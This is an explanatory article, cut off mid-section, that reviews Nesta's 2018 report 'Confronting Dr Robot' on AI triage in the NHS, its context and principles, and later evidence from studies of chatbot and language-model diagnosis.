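# Confronting Dr Robot: Nesta's 2018 report on people-powered AI in health

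## What is Confronting Dr Robot, and why was it written?

*Confronting Dr Robot: Creating a people-powered future for AI in health* is a report on artificial intelligence in healthcare that Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published on 2 May 2018. John Loder and Lydia Nicholas, who wrote it, did not expect AI to replace doctors soon. They expected most patients to encounter it earlier, as software that asks about symptoms and advises whether to seek help. Such software performs triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and which service should provide it. Loder and Nicholas thought it could become the "front door" to the National Health Service (NHS) in as little as five years, and that a poor version would keep people from getting NHS care. They wanted patients and clinicians to shape the software before the market settled, and offered five principles and four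 recommendations for doing so.

### Nesta and people-powered health

Nesta is a charity that uses its own endowment to fund research, grants and investments. In 2015 it set up a Health Lab under Halima Khan to bring together its work on health and ageing. By the time of the report, Nesta had backed more than 100 local health systems and organisations with over £20 million within a few years.

The idea of people-powered health predates the Lab. In a history of its health work, Nesta traces it to "co-production", in which public services design and deliver solutions with the people who use them. Six English teams tried this in an 18-month programme that began in 2011. Two years later, Nesta estimated that the NHS in England could save at least £4.4 billion a year by involving patients, families and communities more directly in managing long-term conditions.

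Nesta's *Introducing Health Lab* defines "people-powered health" word by word. The "people" are citizens who live with health conditions and work as partners with professionals. "Powered" means that a motivated workforce helps them gain control over their own health, without implying that clinicians must lose control as a result. "Health" covers social life as well as medicine. The paper already anticipates predictive analytics that would let services target care earlier. Bland, Khan, Loder and colleagues had also published a Nesta report on the NHS in 2030 to coincide with the Lab's launch. Loder therefore already had a standard for judging AI, which explains why *Confronting Dr Robot* gives more space to who decides, who understands and who can object than to how accurate the software is.

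Nesta's (2018) press release names only Loder, then the Health Lab's head of strategy, as author. Nesta's publication page also credits Nicholas, a senior researcher in its Explorations team.

### The spring of 2018

The NHS had just come through a very bad winter. In March 2018, 15.4% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E), the worst level since data collection began, and only five of 137 major departments met the national target, according to Nuffield Trust's *Combined performance summary* (2018). In a 2016 British Medical Association survey, 84% of general practitioners (GPs) called their workload unmanageable or excessive, according to MIT Technology Review's *Your next doctor’s appointment might be with an AI* (2018). Nuffield Trust's *Sharp drop in public satisfaction with the NHS, new analysis shows* reported that public satisfaction with GP services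 had fallen seven points in a year to 65%, the lowest since surveying began in 1983.

Loder and Nicholas thought part of this pressure was avoidable. According to research they cited, 20% of GP appointments and 19% of A&E attendances were for minor problems treatable at home. The A&E figure deserves some caution because it came from the Proprietary Association of Great Britain, the trade body for makers of branded over-the-counter medicines, whose members profit when people treat themselves.

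A company was already selling an answer. Babylon Health, a London start-up, had launched GP at Hand in November 2017 as a free NHS service that let patients book appointments and talk to a doctor by smartphone. To join, patients had to leave their existing practice, as NHS England's *GP at Hand* explains. NHS England had lodged a formal objection to the service's expansion, according to Digital Health's *CCG drops Babylon asthma AI pilot* (2018), which also reported that local health commissioners in Southwark had abandoned a separate Babylon trial for asthma. (The company went bankrupt in 2023, as Powell (2026), in *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, recounts.)

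Babylon was also supplying a chatbot for a trial of an alternative to NHS 111, the telephone line for urgent but non-emergency problems. Digital Health reported that NHS England and commissioners in north central London set up the trial. It was to run for six months in an area of about 1.2 million people. According to pharmaphorum's *Chatbot will help deal with calls to NHS 111*, the app offered only triage, so users who were told to contact their GP had to do so themselves. In its press release, Nesta confuses the two schemes and calls the 111 trial by a garbled version of GP at Hand's name.

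MIT Technology Review reported that around 40,000 people chose the app. Between late January and early October 2017, the app directed 40% of its users to treat themselves, about three times the proportion among people who spoke to a human operator. The app and the operators each sent 21% of people to emergency care. These figures suggest the app could reduce demand, but its users chose it themselves and may have had milder complaints than the callers. The figures also don't show whether the advice was right.

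NHS planners had larger ambitions for AI. The Week's *NHS 111 inquiries to be handled by AI, leaked report suggests* describes a leaked evaluation predicting that algorithms would handle almost 16 million inquiries by 2020, a third of those made to 111. Five days before Nesta launched its report, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced that the cardiologist Eric Topol would review how to train tens of thousands of NHS staff in new technology, according to the government notice *Review announced into training NHS staff to use AI and robotics* (2018).

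In 2016, after public resistance, NHS England closed care.data, a plan to gather patients' GP records into a central database. Loder and Nicholas wrote that such episodes had turned data governance into a "third rail" that no major organisation wanted to touch. They warned that if the public sector held back, private companies would build the datasets anyway, through partnerships, wearable devices and purchases of healthcare providers, and would keep the rewards.

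Nesta was one of several organisations that wrote about AI that year. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial Intelligence AI in healthcare and research* lists reports from the House of Lords, the Royal Society, the think tank Reform, and Future Advocacy with Wellcome. Nesta's report differed from these in its attention to how patients would experience AI.

### The AI that the report considered

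Loder and Nicholas used "AI" loosely, for computers that perform tasks people usually associate with human minds. They concentrated on machine learning, chatbots and IBM Watson because their interviewees mentioned these most often. These are different kinds of thing (a technique, a type of product and one company's brand), but each was used for a different medical task.

In machine learning, a program derives its own rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A program trained on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs, for example, can sort new ones. By 2018 researchers had used machine learning to detect diabetic eye damage and skin cancer from images, and in both cases the programs performed about as well as trained clinicians. Another project detected Parkinson's disease from voice recordings by picking up slight differences in fine motor control. The companies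 that Loder and Nicholas cited included Skin Analytics, which makes software to detect skin cancer. Nesta's history, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, lists the company as a recent Nesta investment.

All these successes came from tightly constrained tasks, such as giving a yes or no answer from a scan. Caring for an older patient with several long-term conditions is different, because the clinician has to combine medical knowledge with psychology, tact and an awareness of local services. Systems are called narrow AI when they do well on a specific task with a certain kind of data but cannot make broad judgements. Khan returned to this point when Babylon announced that its software had matched human doctors on a medical exam. In a response that Nesta published, she said that answering an exam question is also a narrow task and that passing does not make a good doctor.

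AI was also limited by medical records, which are often incomplete and leave out much of what doctors know. Alastair Pickering, a clinical lead at NHS Digital, told Nesta that a doctor treating a frail older person with no social support would decide differently at two in the morning than at two in the afternoon. Software that learns from the record would have only the decision, without the circumstances that led to it.

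Even accurate records can mislead, as a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center found when it tried to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. The hospital wanted to admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks, a form of machine learning whose internal logic is hard for people to read, gave the best predictions. But the hospital routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they almost never developed complications. Asthma therefore appeared to lower risk, and a model trained on the hospital's data recommended treating some of the most vulnerable patients as outpatients. The researchers caught the mistake because they had also built a model with readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers risk. They concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same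 pattern, even though nobody could see it in them.

Chatbots had a wider range of uses. A health chatbot in 2018 combined a conversational interface, often built with machine learning, with an organised store of medical knowledge. (Today's chatbots instead use large language models, which generate replies from patterns learned across vast amounts of text.) Some only gave information, like the one Arthritis Research UK offered to people with arthritis. Ada, Your.MD and Babylon also suggested a tentative diagnosis and a course of action. Woebot delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and a randomised trial found that it reduced symptoms of depression.

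Outside mental health, Loder and Nicholas found little good evidence for any of these tools. A triage chatbot can give a false negative, reassuring someone who needs care, or a false positive, sending someone to a doctor unnecessarily. A developer who fears lawsuits will try hardest to avoid false negatives, which may send many worried but healthy people to GP surgeries.

IBM Watson's cancer product came closest to competing with doctors. It read a patient's records, compared them with knowledge from clinicians and published research, and recommended a treatment. A hospital in Mongolia was using it without supervision from a cancer specialist. IBM pointed to a study in Bangalore in which Watson agreed with the local team of specialists in 96% of lung cancer cases, 93% of rectal cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. But IBM employees co-wrote that study, and agreement with one team does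 not prove better outcomes for patients. Clinicians had trained the system on wealthy American patients and American guidelines, so doctors in South Korea could not follow some of its advice because the local health insurance did not cover the drugs. Loder and Nicholas were right to be wary. A Danish public healthcare provider's partnership with Watson folded at the end of 2018, and a former official involved in the negotiations called the product "very oversold", according to Eurozine's *A computer is all you need*.

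Loder and Nicholas left out artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do the full range of tasks a human mind can. Most of the experts they interviewed thought it would take fundamental breakthroughs, and the field's history gave reason for patience. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that machines would do any human work within 20 years. Leaving it out kept the report close to products the NHS might buy and limited its five-year forecast to extensions of existing technology. Loder and Nicholas joked that an AI capable of a doctor's holistic judgement could probably write their report as well. Language models can now write such reports, but they arrived well before anyone had settled whether they can exercise that judgement.

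### How Nesta made the report

*Confronting Dr Robot* has no methods section. Loder and Nicholas refer several times to expert interviews but don't say how many they held, whom they interviewed or what they asked. They also don't describe a literature review. Their endnotes mix journal articles with news stories and company websites, which is reasonable for a policy essay but far from a systematic search.

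The acknowledgements thank 18 people outside Nesta for "insight and assistance", without separating interviewees from other helpers. They include Pickering, Geoff Huggins, the Scottish Government's director for digital health, and Indra Joshi, who later co-edited NHS England's 2019 report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*. The report identifies none of the 18 as a patient. Some may well have had long illnesses, but nothing suggests that Nesta consulted anyone as a patient. This is an awkward gap in a report whose main demand is that patients take part from the start.

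Patients appear instead as characters, in four invented scenarios:

- Omar, a warehouse worker with undiagnosed lupus, cannot make a triage app understand his symptoms. He learns to type phrases such as "stabbing pains" to get an appointment, and the doctor marks his record for gaming the system.
- Selina, who has had cancer before, gets an early diagnosis from a breath test, uses a chatbot at night and exposes bias in her clinic's software.
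- Harpreet, a GP, sees fewer patients for longer because AI handles routine work.
- Daniel, a retired lung specialist, signs off AI decisions that he cannot understand.

The stories make abstract risks easy to picture, but they are not evidence that any of the risks is likely. Omar's story has the best support, which came from real patients. In September 2017 commissioners in north-west London had six patient focus groups test Babylon's symptom checker. Participants warned that some people would game it to get a GP appointment, and the commissioners cancelled their planned pilot, as Pulse's *Babylon GP appointment app raises fears of patients ‘gaming’ system* reported. Nesta could have held focus groups of its own, since six are not a large undertaking.

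### The Populus poll

Nesta came closest to asking the public when the polling company Populus surveyed 2,057 adults in Great Britain through its online panel on 24 April 2018. The report was published eight days later, so the answers can hardly have shaped its argument. They appear in the press release but not in the report.

Of those adults, 85% had consulted Google about symptoms when unwell, and 68% of that group (about 58% of everyone polled) had done so to decide whether to see a doctor. If a health app concluded that they did not need a doctor, 34% would be comfortable following its suggestions for managing the problem themselves. Forty-four percent would be uncomfortable discussing with an AI app or website whether they needed to see a doctor, and 65% of that group (roughly 29% of everyone polled) worried that it would not understand their needs.

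The press release's summary wrongly describes the 34% as people comfortable "having a conversation" with an AI about seeing a doctor, which was the subject of the other question. Because the 34% and the 44% come from different questions, comparing them cannot establish a majority.

A sample of this size gives percentages accurate to within about two points, if the panel resembles the population. The finding about Google is the most reliable because it concerns something people had already done. The rest are first reactions to a product that few respondents had used, and such reactions depend on how the question is worded. When another poll asked about machine learning in diagnosis, without mentioning talking to a machine, 69% thought the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks, according to Nuffield Trust's *Advances in health care technology offer huge potential to improve the NHS*. A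 much later Health Foundation survey asked 8,000 people about "Doctor in Your Pocket", a proposed AI feature in the NHS App. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reported that 49% would use it for non-urgent care and 32% would not. Opinion may have become more favourable since 2018, but the questions differ too much to tell.

Nesta's poll used an online panel, so it also could not reach people who are not online, even though Nesta's press release had warned that AI triage could disempower those without access to technology. When Kantar ran a public dialogue on AI in healthcare in November 2018, it held separate focus groups in Newcastle and Cardiff for 30 digitally excluded people.

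## Where did the report expect AI to enter healthcare, and was it right?

In Nesta's report, Loder and Nicholas predicted that AI would enter healthcare where patients had few good options, because it would be easier to improve on what was available there. They called this complementary AI. They were broadly right about where AI would enter, since many people now ask software about their symptoms before they see a doctor. But they expected this to happen too soon, and they did not foresee that people would turn to general-purpose chatbots that no health service had chosen.

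### Why filling a gap is easier than replacing a doctor

Loder and Nicholas argued that software could replace a doctor only if it was better in nearly all circumstances, so that a doctor working alongside it would add almost nothing. They thought this was a long way off. They expected doctors to keep an advantage with rare diseases and unusual symptoms, because people can learn from a handful of examples while machine learning needs a great many. Doctors also have common sense, and would notice a foreign object in a scan. Patients trust their doctors and know who is responsible when something goes wrong, and Loder and Nicholas thought the public would hold anything that threatened this to a very high standard.

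A tool that fills a gap doesn't need to be nearly as good as one that competes with an established service. Before a patient first contacts a doctor, the main alternative is often a web search, and Loder and Nicholas described online advice as unreliable, contradictory and too general to help in a particular case. They followed the innovation theorist Clayton Christensen, who argued that new technologies often become established where people have few good alternatives. They also thought AI could easily enter healthcare through dull work such as counting abnormal cells in a sample, but said little about this because it would hardly affect relations between patients and doctors.

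A gap may exist because the problem is hard, which weakens this argument. Loder and Nicholas also had no measure of how well people manage with a web search, so they could not know how well AI would have to perform to improve on it. A later experiment suggests that people manage better with a web search than Loder and Nicholas assumed.

### The three uses

Confronting Dr Robot identified advice and triage before seeing a doctor as the most likely way for AI to enter healthcare. A good tool would send people to the right place, including those who would otherwise wait too long and become sicker, and would prepare them for the appointment. The risks were that a bad tool could give unsafe advice or fill GP surgeries with healthy people. If the NHS made patients use it, the tool could also become another obstacle to getting care, especially for people with complicated or unusual problems.

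The hoped-for savings rested on an estimate that about a fifth of visits to GPs and A&E were for problems treatable at home. The A&E figure came from a trade body. The GP figure came from a 2010 study, already eight years old, which counted 51.4 million GP consultations for complaints such as dandruff, heartburn and fungal nail infections, according to Nesta's press release. Both figures also depend on hindsight. A patient with chest pain may learn that it was heartburn only at the end of the appointment, and Loder and Nicholas accepted that most such patients could not have known beforehand. A fifth is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of visits that could be avoided than to an estimate of it.

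The second use was proactive care, in which software monitors people with long-term conditions and sends an alert when they get worse. An app from the company Cordio, for example, checked the voices of people with congestive heart failure for signs of fluid around the lungs before other symptoms appeared. Patients could get help sooner and skip unnecessary routine check-ups. But an oversensitive monitor would overwhelm clinicians with alerts, and patients would learn to ignore it. Constant monitoring could also feel like nagging, and filling in missing data could take time away from conversation. AI had a less obvious gap to fill here than in triage. Remote monitoring had existed for years and had never quite become mainstream, despite considerable government investment. Loder and Nicholas thought better analysis of the data would change that, which assumes that poor analysis had held it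 back.

The third use was an automated second opinion. A patient could compare a local hospital's treatment plan with one from software trained at a leading cancer centre, then question the doctor on more equal terms. Managers could run the same comparison across many doctors to find unexplained differences in treatment. Loder and Nicholas feared that managers would do this before the software was good enough, and that doctors would feel pressure to follow it. They stressed that the evidence in 2018 did not justify holding doctors to an AI's standard.

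That evidence is now much stronger. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported tests of an OpenAI model on real emergency cases. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). In one case it correctly identified from the records that a patient's history of lupus might explain the symptoms, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) recounts. Omar, in Nesta's scenario, also has lupus, but his app had only what he managed to type, not a medical record.

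A good second opinion also has to change what the doctor does. In two earlier studies that Bean, Payne and colleagues cite, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. Loder and Nicholas had made what the doctor adds to the AI their test for replacement, and on these two tasks the doctor's involvement made the result worse.

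### The arithmetic of the "worried well"

Loder and Nicholas worried most about the demand that a cautious triage tool could create. A triage tool's sensitivity is the share of people needing care whom it sends to care, and its specificity is the share of people not needing care whom it tells to stay at home. A developer can usually raise one only by lowering the other.

Suppose one million people use a tool and 5% of them, or 50,000, need care. These numbers and the two settings below are hypothetical.

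| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 80% | 2,500 | 190,000 |
| More cautious | 99% | 60% | 500 | 380,000 |

The cautious setting catches 2,000 more people who need care, but it also sends another 190,000 to a doctor who do not need one, or 95 needless visits for each extra person caught. Even on the standard setting, only one in five people sent to a doctor needs one. Healthy users outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1, so a modest error rate among the healthy produces very many needless visits.

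Whether this adds to the NHS's workload depends on what the same people would have done without the tool. If 300,000 of the healthy users would have gone to a doctor anyway, the standard setting reduces visits by 110,000 and the cautious one increases them by 80,000. Accuracy figures alone therefore cannot show whether a triage tool reduces demand. That requires a comparison with similar patients who get the usual service.

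### GP at Hand and the five-year forecast

Loder and Nicholas expected Babylon's GP at Hand, which included a triage chatbot, to provide some of this evidence. Critics had complained that no independent evidence supported the service, and a review was under way. Loder and Nicholas thought data would soon show whether the service gave safe advice and reduced unnecessary demand. If it did both, they expected the NHS to adopt it widely.

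The argument over AI in healthcare intensified in June 2018, when Babylon announced that its software had scored 81% on questions like those in the qualifying exam for trainee GPs, where the average pass mark had been 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners replied that no app could do what a GP does. In an article for HSJ, Nesta attributed the heat of such exchanges partly to the high stakes.

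The independent evaluation, which Ipsos MORI published in 2019, found that GP at Hand's patients were younger and generally healthier than those of other practices. This made the service a poor test of Nesta's concerns, which were greatest for people with several illnesses or complex social needs. The experiment ended when Babylon went bankrupt in 2023. The bankruptcy does not show whether the chatbot's advice was sound, but the NHS lost its best-known example of AI triage in the year by which Nesta thought such tools could be commonplace.

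Nesta worded that forecast in several ways. The report said "as little as five years", given continued progress, investment and pressure on the health service. Nesta's press release said apps for diagnosis and triage could be commonplace in GP surgeries and A&E if the technology fulfilled technologists' predictions. Loder, quoted in the release, went further and said AI could be the first thing many NHS patients encountered. All three versions use "could", which makes them hard to refute, but as a guide to planning they were several years early. The NHS is only now putting an AI triage tool into its national app. Digital tools help with triage in parts of the NHS, but people still review the decisions, and triage without human oversight is still being discussed, according to primary care researchers at the University of Oxford.

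Meanwhile, ChatGPT was released in late 2022, about six months before the five years were up, and people soon began to ask it about their health. Surveys in the United States suggest that one adult in six consults an AI chatbot for health information at least once a month. Loder and Nicholas had imagined products built for health, which the NHS could choose, test or refuse, but patients can use a general chatbot without the NHS having a contract for it.

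### What happens when people ask a chatbot

The best evidence on whether these chatbots help comes from a randomised experiment that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up lists of relevant conditions.

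Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

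People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. This is a problem for the theory of complementary AI, which was based on the assumption that the usual alternatives were easy to improve on.

In 16 of the 30 chat transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added some later in only seven of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. Users had little way of knowing which suggestion to trust, since only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly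 told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The experiment is limited because its participants were not ill, and a person in real pain may describe it better or worse than someone working from a script. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Omar's app failed him in much the same way, and a model with more medical knowledge won't help someone like him much unless it can also elicit the details he leaves out.

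Products made for health have not solved the problem either. In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, and found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It advised patients with impending respiratory failure or a dangerous complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours, when they needed to go straight to an emergency department.

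Loder and Nicholas had instead expected developers to err on the side of caution. People in Bean and colleagues' experiment also tended to underestimate how urgent their problem was, with or without a chatbot. A flood of worried well is still possible, since a tool can miss emergencies and also alarm healthy people, but false negatives deserve at least as much attention as the report gave to needless demand.

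### Did clinical judgement need a breakthrough?

Loder and Nicholas thought that machines would probably need a fundamental breakthrough before they could make the broad judgements that much of medicine requires. A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 is the hardest test of that claim so far. Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

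*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explained the method. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. MAI-DxO itself is one language model playing five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work.

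In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and diagnosed the patient correctly for $795.

These results contradict one of the report's reasons for thinking doctors would be hard to replace. Loder and Nicholas expected people to do better than AI with rare diseases, but MAI-DxO's lead over physicians was 47 percentage points on the strangest cases and 33 on the more typical ones. A language model can draw on everything in its training data about a disease, so it does not need thousands of labelled examples, and it does not have to specialise as doctors must. However, the physicians in the 2025 version were all generalists,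 who in practice would refer many such patients to specialists. Microsoft did not compare the system with specialist teams.

Language models may be the breakthrough that Loder and Nicholas had in mind. The chatbots of 2018 could not have done this. If so, they were right that medicine needed something new, but did not expect it so soon. However, diagnosis is only part of the judgement they described. The benchmark scores the diagnosis and the cost of the tests, but not the decision about whether Pickering's frail patient can safely go home at two in the morning.

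Simulated cases also leave out healthy people. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that none of the journal patients was well or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false positives. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the newer emergency cases come from a database of emergency room admissions, so those patients had already reached a hospital. A triage tool is mostly used by people who have not reached one, and in the illustration above 95% of them needed no care. High accuracy on sick patients is little guide to how many people who need no care the system would send to a doctor.

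The simulated patient is also unusually helpful. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older tests because "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". The gatekeeper doesn't volunteer a summary, but it answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language. A real patient might deny having drunk hand sanitiser. Bean and colleagues checked how much this matters by repeating their experiment with language models playing the patients. The chatbots did better with these simulated patients than with people, and the results only weakly matched those from human participants.

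Microsoft's next study should be more informative. Patients in the emergency department waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. MAI-DxO will be used for triage, the use that Loder and Nicholas had put first.

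## What does People Powered AI require, and can it be achieved?

Loder and Nicholas called health AI "People Powered" if it met five principles: control, simplicity, dialogue, equity and accountability. A health service could check most of these cheaply by asking patients. Accountability is harder to check, and Loder and Nicholas gave no test for it, though they said the other principles depended on it. They also accepted that doctors might be unable to check some of the most valuable medical AI, and they overstated what the law would do for patients. When researchers later asked members of the public to choose between accuracy and explanations in healthcare, about nine in ten chose accuracy.

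### The principles and their tests

Nesta's report sets out the principles in a table, which comes to roughly this:

| Principle | What AI should do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Help people understand their health sooner and know what to do about it | Patients report more understanding, control and confidence |
| Simplicity | Resolve problems faster, and hand over to a person when a problem is beyond it | Patients report less time, fewer steps and less frustration |
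| Dialogue | Support the conversation between doctor and patient without scripting it or using up its time | Patients and professionals report better conversations |
| Equity | Avoid widening health inequalities, and help disadvantaged people most | The measures above, compared between groups |
| Accountability | Be open to understanding, questioning and challenge | None |

Loder and Nicholas said these principles apply to any humane healthcare, which makes them easy to agree with. The four invented scenarios show more clearly what the principles would require.

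### The four scenarios

Omar's story shows nearly every principle being broken. His employer gives him a wearable tracker, but he can see only how close he is to the company's targets, and he loses points when he is in too much pain to exercise. The NHS triage app recommends rest, an exercise routine and iron supplements. He eventually gets an appointment by lying, but the doctor has to follow a script so that AI can analyse doctors' decisions. The doctor notices that Omar looks very well, a "glow" that is a classic sign of autoimmune disease, but the system has nowhere to record it. Omar finds a lupus group through an online advert, then crowdfunds a private appointment and access to his own tracker data, which leads to a diagnosis.

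Omar's diagnosis takes five years, which Loder and Nicholas say was also the average in 2017. His care is unpleasant in new ways, but he waits no longer than the average patient did without AI. The scenario is therefore a better argument that AI could harm patients' dignity than that it could cause clinical harm.

Selina's story is the hopeful one. After a breath test detects her colon cancer early, she chooses one of several chatbots on an NHS-accredited platform, and reads more detailed answers as her anxiety fades. She and her oncologist decide on her treatment with the help of AI. One sleepless night, on a forum where patients analyse open data on the quality of care, she discovers that her clinic is much worse than average at managing side effects in older women. She complains, and the software's supplier finds that it had used biased historical data. She has finished treatment by the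 time the supplier fixes the problem.

Selina finds the software's bias by comparing results across many patients, without asking the software to explain its decisions. Open data lets her hold the supplier to account, whereas an explanation of her own treatment might have revealed nothing. But Selina reads medical studies at night, and equity can't depend on every clinic having a patient like her.

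Harpreet, the GP, sees at most 25 patients a day, down from a peak of 40 to 60. AI flags that her patient Carly, who has Crohn's disease and arthritis, is losing weight and taking her medicine irregularly. In a 20-minute appointment, Harpreet shows Carly that her worst pain follows missed doses. Carly reveals that her relationship has broken down, which no sensor had detected, and agrees to try a meal and medication service and a support group. She is less impressed by the sensor she has been swallowing, because she had already told Harpreet where the pain was.

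Daniel, the retired lung specialist, has very little time for each AI decision he signs off. He cannot follow the algorithm's reasoning, and intellectual property law protects the algorithm. His employer wants his signature partly to get around laws that require algorithms to be explainable.

Loder and Nicholas present Harpreet's work as good and Daniel's as bad, but the two jobs are more alike than that suggests. Harpreet approves "a few dozen" of the AI's suggestions in half an hour, which leaves her about a minute for each. She can query a suggestion and phone the patient, and Daniel can send a decision back. The difference is that Harpreet understands what she is approving, but a busy GP could easily start approving suggestions without understanding them, as Daniel does, without anyone deciding that she should.

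### What the tests leave out

Almost all the tests rely on what patients say about their care. This works better for measuring simplicity than control, because patients are the best judges of their own frustration but can feel well informed and be wrong. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot wrongly told one user to lie down in a dark room. The answer was quick and clear, and a real patient might have reported feeling more confident after getting it.

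Surveys can also miss people who give up on an app, who may be those it served worst. The equity test only compares the same survey answers between groups, so a tool that served everyone equally badly would pass. It also sets no limit on how large a gap is acceptable. Loder and Nicholas recognised that bias could be hard to see, citing an American algorithm that overstated the risk of reoffending for black people and understated it for white people, even though race was not one of its inputs.

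Clinical safety is not one of the five principles. Loder and Nicholas clearly thought it essential, since they warned repeatedly about unsafe advice and wanted real-world trials partly to prevent it. They may have assumed that regulators would deal with it separately. But they wanted the NHS to require products to follow the principles, and a buyer who used them as a checklist could approve a tool without checking how many emergencies it missed.

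The principles can also conflict. A triage app that asked enough questions to draw out the symptoms Omar had forgotten would take longer and might annoy healthy users. It would be less simple but probably safer, and the principles include no way to weigh simplicity against safety.

### Accountability and the asthma rule

Loder and Nicholas wanted people to be able to understand and question AI at least about as well as they can a human expert, and they wanted someone to be clearly responsible for correcting mistakes and learning from them. Today's chatbots may only appear to meet the first requirement. Anyone can ask one why it recommended rest and get a fluent answer, but that answer is more generated text and may not describe what led to the recommendation.

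Nesta's best evidence for accountability was the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the original account, differs from Nesta's in some details. The project dates from the mid-1990s, and its models predicted death, not "severe complications". On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler method whose workings people can read, scored 0.77, but the researchers still chose it for use with patients.

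The researchers could have corrected the neural network's mistake about asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment and survived more often, the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see it and correct it by changing one number.

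Loder and Nicholas left out the second half of the paper, which weakens the supposed choice between accuracy and readability. Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom about 11% had died, and built a model of this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the patient's predicted chance of dying, and g converts it to a scale on which separate contributions add up. β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is the contribution of one feature, such as age or asthma, and a doctor can view it as a graph. The last term covers pairs of features that matter in combination. The model used 46 features and only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

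The new model's graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients got care sooner. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based system that exposed the asthma problem had produced no rule about chest pain. A readable model can therefore reveal some faults in an unreadable one, but it may not reveal all of them.

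This approach works well with a few dozen measurements but would be much harder to apply to a language model that reads whatever a patient types. Loder and Nicholas accept that some medical AI may be useful because it combines more factors than a person can follow. One project at University College London was using brain scans to predict which stroke patients would benefit from speech therapy. If such predictions became good enough, experts could test and accredit the system centrally, but a local doctor would have no other way to reach the same judgement and so could rarely overrule it. The doctor would become more of a guide and advocate for the patient.

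Loder and Nicholas stressed that this might never happen, since 20 years of expectations about genetic data had not led to personalised treatment on any significant scale. But they never reconciled it with their fifth principle. If accountability requires a doctor to be able to question each decision, this kind of AI fails however many lives it saves. If central testing is enough, Daniel's inability to follow the reasoning matters much less, and his main problem is that nobody seems to have tested the system properly.

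### Is there a right to an explanation?

To support accountability, Loder and Nicholas wanted the UK to keep a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allowed for this right. The GDPR is an EU law that took effect about three weeks after their report came out.

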